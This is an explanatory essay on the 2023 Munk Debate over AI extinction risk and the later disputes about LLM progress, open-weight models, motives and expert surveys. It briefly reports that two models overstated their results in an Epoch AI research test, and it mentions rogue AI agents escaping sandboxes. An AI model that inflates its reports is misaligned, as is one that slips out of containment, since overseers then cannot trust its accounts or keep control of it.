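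Bengio replied in the comments to correct von Wendt, who had listed him as putting the existential risk at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio explained that the figure was the probability that superhuman AI would be built at all, and that it came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

Not all the readers agreed that the better side had lost. One thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, including that AI might help with other existential risks. He accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof by demanding evidence that AI was safe, but still moved towards Bengio because the sceptics had told him nothing new. Another reader accepted that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but said this only made a hostile machine possible, and that LeCun could still be right that developers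 would easily avoid building one. That objection is fair against anyone who argues from the possibility alone. In a podcast commentary listed in Chartable's *Munk Debate on AI*, the speakers also sided with Mitchell and found Bengio's case too speculative.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Munk AI debate* who was worried about extinction complained that Bengio and Tegmark never explained step by step how it would happen.

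Byrnes published that post five days after the debate. He agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, but most of his complaints applied to everyone on stage. He listed five ways in which the two sides had talked past each other:

1. They disagreed about whether to count efforts at prevention. LeCun said there was no threat because people would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that they would deal with it. To a visitor, fires spreading through a city are not much of a problem. To the fire chief they are a constant one.
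2. They drifted into how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. The motion mentioned neither. If astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat.
3. They picked arguments partly for the mood these created.
4. They drifted into policy. Byrnes thinks alcoholism is a big problem, but he does not want Prohibition back.
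5. Mitchell in particular drifted into priorities. Calling extinction a distraction from present harms assumes that the risk is tiny, which is what she had to show.

The confusion about prevention probably mattered more than Byrnes thought. He considered it minor, but LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides even though they agreed that human-level AI might be fairly close and would need a new kind of safety engineering.

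In his FAQ, Bengio responded to LeCun's comparison of AI to early aviation. He said he used to think exactly the same way, but with over 100 million people using ChatGPT, AI was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He added that licensing, audits and tests of dangerous abilities do not require knowing what a superhuman system will look like. He agreed that good AI could help defend against bad AI, provided someone first learned how to make a powerful system safe.

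### Do LLMs lead to human-level AI?

The speakers' clearest testable disagreement was about LLMs. Bengio and Tegmark thought recent progress in LLMs was a good reason to expect superhuman AI soon, although Bengio believed LLMs still lacked deliberate reasoning, which he called "System 2". LeCun and Mitchell thought LLMs were a dead end. So did Byrnes, but he still put the chance of extinction within fifty years above 10 per cent, because he expected other methods to succeed. The worry about extinction could therefore have been justified even if LLMs had failed, but their success undermines Mitchell's reason for dismissing it.

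In his interview with Griffiths, LeCun bet that auto-regressive LLMs would disappear "within five years", or by June 2028, because systems that could reason and plan would replace them. One of von Wendt's readers responded "We'll see about that" and called the prediction audacious.

In talks that year LeCun also gave a mathematical reason. Suppose each token an LLM writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

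P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 10,000. The formula is correct if its assumptions hold, but the assumption that a mistake can never be repaired is weak. The formula does not apply to a model that goes back and corrects its errors.

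By November 2023 he was tweeting that scaling up auto-regressive LLMs was "giving diminishing returns" and that the next leap would come from a new architecture. In tweets from that month, collected on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, he also warned against mistaking an LLM's approximate retrieval for reasoning.

Results in mathematics since then have gone strongly against that forecast. The best score on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane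 can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of which computations are hard. That proof is hard to describe as retrieval, because Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says it invents a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026).

The best recent evidence for LeCun's side comes from AI research. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they had already been exposed to the method,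 so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. This is only one task, and most human attempts to invent a training method also fail. Still, the result suggests that skill at proving theorems does not automatically carry over to research in which each idea needs a slow and expensive experiment.

LeCun's defenders can object that the systems of 2026 are not what he meant by auto-regressive LLMs. As far as the companies have disclosed, the leading models still produce one token after another. But developers now also train them with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning, try several approaches and abandon bad ones before answering. The models can also run code, use proof checkers and be run in groups. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live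 Science, September 2026), though credit for that result is in dispute.

LeCun was right that predicting the next token and answering straight away would not be enough. In November 2023 he wrote that labs needed to replace token prediction with planning, and that nearly all the top ones were working on it. Instead, they built something like planning out of token prediction. The LLM stayed at the centre of the system, and mathematics and software have not so far needed the separate world model he thought necessary. As of December 2026 his bet has about eighteen months left, and he looks likely to lose it. He may still be right about robots and the physical world, which were always the stronger part of his case.

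### LeCun and Mitchell since the debate

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he now chairs AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in July that he left to build world models and still considers LLMs a dead end. Investors have backed the idea with about $1 billion, so he now has a financial as well as a reputational stake in the forecast. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports both that sum and his warning of a "big bubble explosion" at the AI labs.

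LeCun has since given some ground. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report of the event, Park (2026) also reports him saying that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In 2023 he had called the same kind of system "intrinsically unsafe". The two remarks are compatible if he thinks fine-tuning is good enough for machines too weak to take over, and he did say in Seoul that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity. But the exception for mathematics and software is large, because AI systems are made of software.

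Mitchell has continued to argue against hype. In a public conversation at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whose transcript they published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she described asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant in it. The picture included an elephant, but ChatGPT told her there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot and the image generator were separate programs, so the chatbot could not see the picture. Mitchell's 2023 claim that AI systems have no agency has held up less well than her warnings about exaggeration, because companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, whether or not those systems want anything.

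LeCun was still not worried about extinction at all when he spoke to Forlini (2026) for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. He may well be right about the cause, but in June 2023 he had told Griffiths that people need not fear early versions of human-level AI because developers would keep them "in the sandbox". The leaks are therefore failures of one of the safeguards he was counting on.

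## The autumn quarrel over open source, motives and expert opinion

In October 2023, four months after the Munk Debate, LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He meant people who did not believe in extinction scenarios, or who thought that humans could make AI safe and that open source was the best way to do it. Open-source models, more precisely called open-weight models, have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta had released one, Llama 2, that July. Governments were now deciding whether to restrict such releases, so the argument about extinction had a practical consequence it had mostly lacked in the spring.

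### October and November 2023

LeCun posted his appeal on Facebook, where it drew more than 150 comments, VentureBeat reported. Bengio answered that nobody yet knew how to design powerful AI that was safe, and compared open-sourcing such systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that a lot of money was already going into making AI reliable, and that AI was meant to enhance human intelligence rather than hurt anyone. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, defended the comparison with weapons. Bengio agreed and said that restricting access to powerful systems would reduce the harm, though never to zero.

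LeCun posted the same appeal on X, where it got about 2,100 likes. This count and those below come from an archive of his posts that starts in late 2023, so it doesn't include the April exchange with Yudkowsky.

On 29 October Tegmark asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". (He may have meant YHNIWYATA, a hashtag LeCun had recently proposed, for "You Have No Idea What You Are Talking About".) Tegmark thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for seeing that nobody could refute the case for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that the people doing "massive corporate lobbying" were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to shield themselves from competitors. He also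 said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. The news site DailyAI reproduces both posts.

Hinton joined in two days later. Andrew Ng had told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large tech companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton called this a conspiracy theory and countered that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key" to protect their business.

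LeCun also responded to Ng in a post that got 308 likes. He wrote that at least one Big Tech company, meaning Meta, was open-sourcing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". VentureBeat quotes him as adding that lying was "a big word that I haven't used", although his post had implied that others were lying. He went on to say that some tech leaders were genuinely worried but wrong.

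Hinton wrote the quarrel's best-known line, also on 31 October, after LeCun asked whether Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," Hinton wrote, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones. LeCun said he failed to see the relevance, since AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", according to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*.

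The British government held its AI Safety Summit over the next two days. LeCun attended the first day, but the organisers did not invite him to the second. Bengio, who was to lead an international scientific report announced there, told a reporter that LeCun was claiming there was no problem when "he doesn't know — nobody knows".

In late November Hinton wrote that LeCun thought the risk of an AI takeover was minuscule, and that this meant LeCun put "a big weight on his own opinion" and almost none on those of many equally qualified experts. LeCun replied that Hinton and those experts were starting from wrong assumptions, according to Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*. Tegmark, Ng and Cédric O, a former French minister then working with the French AI company Mistral, were also arguing on X at the time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and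 long-standing critic of deep learning, assessed the dispute in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*. He agreed with Hinton that LeCun was not much of a listener, but thought Hinton's claim that LLMs understand what they say rested on intuition, with no real argument behind it.

The three laureates seem to have stayed on good terms. At the end of October LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and wrote that people "can disagree about important things but still be good friends". The post got about 9,000 likes, more than four times the number for his appeal to the silent majority. That autumn he also admitted giggling at a post that called Hinton a "world-class eccentric" and Bengio a "hopelessly naive idealist".

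### Do open models make AI safer?

LeCun argued that openness makes AI more secure, as it does operating systems, because more people can look for flaws. He also thought that if AI could help attackers find holes in software, it could help defenders find and close them first. Openness did help safety researchers. By that autumn several of them, including Tegmark, were studying the insides of open models such as Llama 2, which outsiders could not do with GPT-4.

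His third argument was about power. He expected people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. If regulators made open models impractical, he wrote, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". This is the strongest of his arguments, and it holds even if he was wrong about extinction.

The comparison with operating systems is weak because open models are harder to fix after release. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, the developers publish a patch and users install it, but if an open model turns out to give useful help with a pathogen, its developer can't alter the copies that people have already downloaded. The users most likely to misuse the model would decline an update, and they can remove its safety training with a little further training of their own. The argument about defenders works well for software,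 where developers can fix a flaw within days of its discovery, but badly for biology, where a vaccine takes months and people have to agree to take it.

LeCun answered that the models gave little help in the first place. An LLM might save a would-be terrorist some time over a search engine, he wrote, but the terrorist would still have to do "the hard lab work". This was reasonable for Llama 2, but the argument depends on how capable a model is, so it weakens as models improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They expected the risk to rise substantially if LLMs reached certain scores on tests of relevant skills.

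Hinton's jibe has a similar problem in reverse. LeCun's reply about design missed the point, because what matters is what people can do with a technology, whatever its makers designed it for. But a nuclear weapon is useful only as a weapon or a threat, so the public loses nothing by being denied it. Restricting a general-purpose technology would deprive the public of a great deal. Somebody has to weigh that loss against the danger, and Hinton didn't do so in his joke.

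As of December 2026, LeCun's 2023 claims about open models have a mixed record. He wrote that they would "soon become unbeatable" and that no laboratory could stay closed and at the frontier for very long. Both predictions have failed so far, since the strongest publicly available models are closed. But he was right that ideas leak. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the leaders by only months, so keeping a dangerous capability closed in one company may delay its spread by less than a year.

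Meta has moved away from LeCun's position. In July 2025, while LeCun still worked there, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights.

A US government directive of 12 June 2026 supports both sides. It suspended access by any foreign national to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes. No government could suspend access to a model that people had already downloaded, which is Bengio's case for caution. For LeCun's side, the directive means that officials in Washington can decide whether a hospital in Lyon may use the best AI.

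### Motives

The regulatory-capture charge was plausible. Companies that have already built expensive models would gain from rules that only rich companies can follow. According to a Google memo leaked in the spring of 2023, open-source developers were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. Hassabis denied any attempt at capture, and LeCun wrote that he knew Hassabis, "at least", was sincere, which weakens the charge against one of the three men he had named.

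The charge of commercial self-interest fits Hinton and Bengio badly. Hinton had given up his job at Google, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal. LeCun worked for Meta, whose strategy at the time was to give its models away. He could fairly say that he had favoured open research long before Meta hired him. But anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because they suit OpenAI must also discount LeCun's reassurances, which suited Meta.

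If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning should make us neither more nor less likely to believe in the danger. A motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Manufacturers of fire doors profit from the strict building codes they lobby for, but fire is still a real danger. Hinton's resignation is also limited evidence, because it shows that at least one prominent person was not warning on a company's behalf, but he could still be mistaken.

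"Inadvertently helping" is a better charge than "lying" because it concerns effects. Hinton and Bengio could be sincere, and even right about the risk, while lobbyists used their names to get bad laws passed. Bengio took this possibility seriously. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he said that governments should listen to independent voices as well as companies, and that concentration of power was "the number two problem" after existential risk. LeCun would have ranked it first. Both men feared the same few companies but disagreed about whether limits on open release would do more to contain AI or to entrench those companies.

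The AI Act deal that EU negotiators reached in December 2023 still allowed developers to release open-source models, which LeCun had feared would be banned. He praised the French, German and Italian governments for not giving in.

### How much weight to give other experts

Hinton's complaint about LeCun's confidence can be put in numbers. Take three equally qualified experts, all invented. One puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent and the other two put it at 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is

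(0.01 + 10 + 10) / 3 ≈ 6.7 per cent,

and the geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root, is

(0.01 × 10 × 10)^(1/3) = 1 per cent.

The arithmetic mean barely depends on how sceptical the first expert is. If that expert said 0.0001 per cent instead, it would still be about 6.7 per cent, whereas the geometric mean would fall to about 0.2. People who study forecasting disagree about which average is better, but on either one, a sceptic who really treats the other two as equals should end up at least a hundred times more worried than before. The invented figures are not far from the real ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at under 0.01 per cent, Hinton at 10 to 20 and Bengio at 20, though it warns that people mean different things by "doom".

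LeCun replies that averaging goes wrong when the other experts share a mistaken assumption, and in principle he is correct. Averaging helps because people make different errors, which partly cancel. If the two worried experts both assume that a capable AI system will seek control, their estimates are closer to one opinion than two. Counting the two estimates as one lowers the geometric mean from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

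Kauk (2026) provides an extreme example of agreement that adds little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 LLMs answered a standard survey question about extinction. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Among human researchers who had answered the same question, the middle nine-tenths of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The models had probably learned from much the same text, including published polls of experts, so asking 241 of them is little more informative than asking a handful.

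But LeCun's reply has a price. Suppose that everything turns on one assumption, that the risk is 10 per cent if it is true and 0.01 per cent if it is false, and that *p* is the probability that it is true. The overall risk is then

*p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 0.01%.

Someone who gives the assumption a 1 per cent chance of being true gets about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the sceptic's figure. To stay below 0.02 per cent, the sceptic must be about 99.9 per cent sure that the assumption is false. LeCun may have had arguments strong enough to justify that certainty, but he did not give them in his posts that autumn, where he mostly repeated that people would design AI to obey.

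Hinton's complaint is ironic, since all three men made their names by giving almost no weight to the many equally qualified experts who thought neural networks were hopeless. LeCun's position is awkward too, because he appealed to a majority of experts in October and then said in November that experts could share a wrong assumption. Knowing how to train a network is only part of knowing what societies will do with it. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, sensibly proposes giving the three more weight than most other sources on AI risk, but less than we would give leading experts on most other problems.

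### What AI researchers thought

In October 2023, LeCun claimed that the "vast majority" of AI scientists and engineers shared his view of the debate. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers the same month (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the answers of 2,778 researchers the following January in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

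The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 5 per cent on two wordings of the question and 10 per cent on a third. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. People who dismiss a risk do not usually give it a 5 per cent chance, so these answers are strong evidence against LeCun's claim if he meant that nearly everyone dismissed the risk.

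Other survey answers supported LeCun's position more. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. About 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research.

The exact percentages deserve little trust because they depend on how the question was phrased. The wording that produced 10 per cent asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI, while one that produced 5 per cent asked about extinction caused by AI in any way, which must be at least as likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times apart, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events.

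Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society for AI research, read the questions and declined because he thought they took the doomers' perspective. Grace replies to such criticisms in *FAQ*, pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same 5 per cent median. This evidence answers fairly well the suspicion that worried people flooded the survey, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because leading questions would influence all respondents.

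A newer and larger survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided that problem by asking an open question about what one thing most worried respondents about AI. It analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent. Just 9 per cent thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Most respondents also agreed that advanced models should be open source, though the survey did not define the term. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and received usable answers from about 4 per cent, a lower response rate than in the earlier survey.

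The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fraud. LeCun was right that few of his colleagues shared Hinton's and Bengio's priorities and that many wanted open models, but he was wrong if he thought they shared his near-certainty that AI would not cause extinction.

More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answer was 2 per cent if progress to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. This threshold is well short of extinction, so the figures do not show that experts have become more worried since 2023.

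Researchers have also misjudged how fast AI would progress. In the 2023 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but it took less than three.
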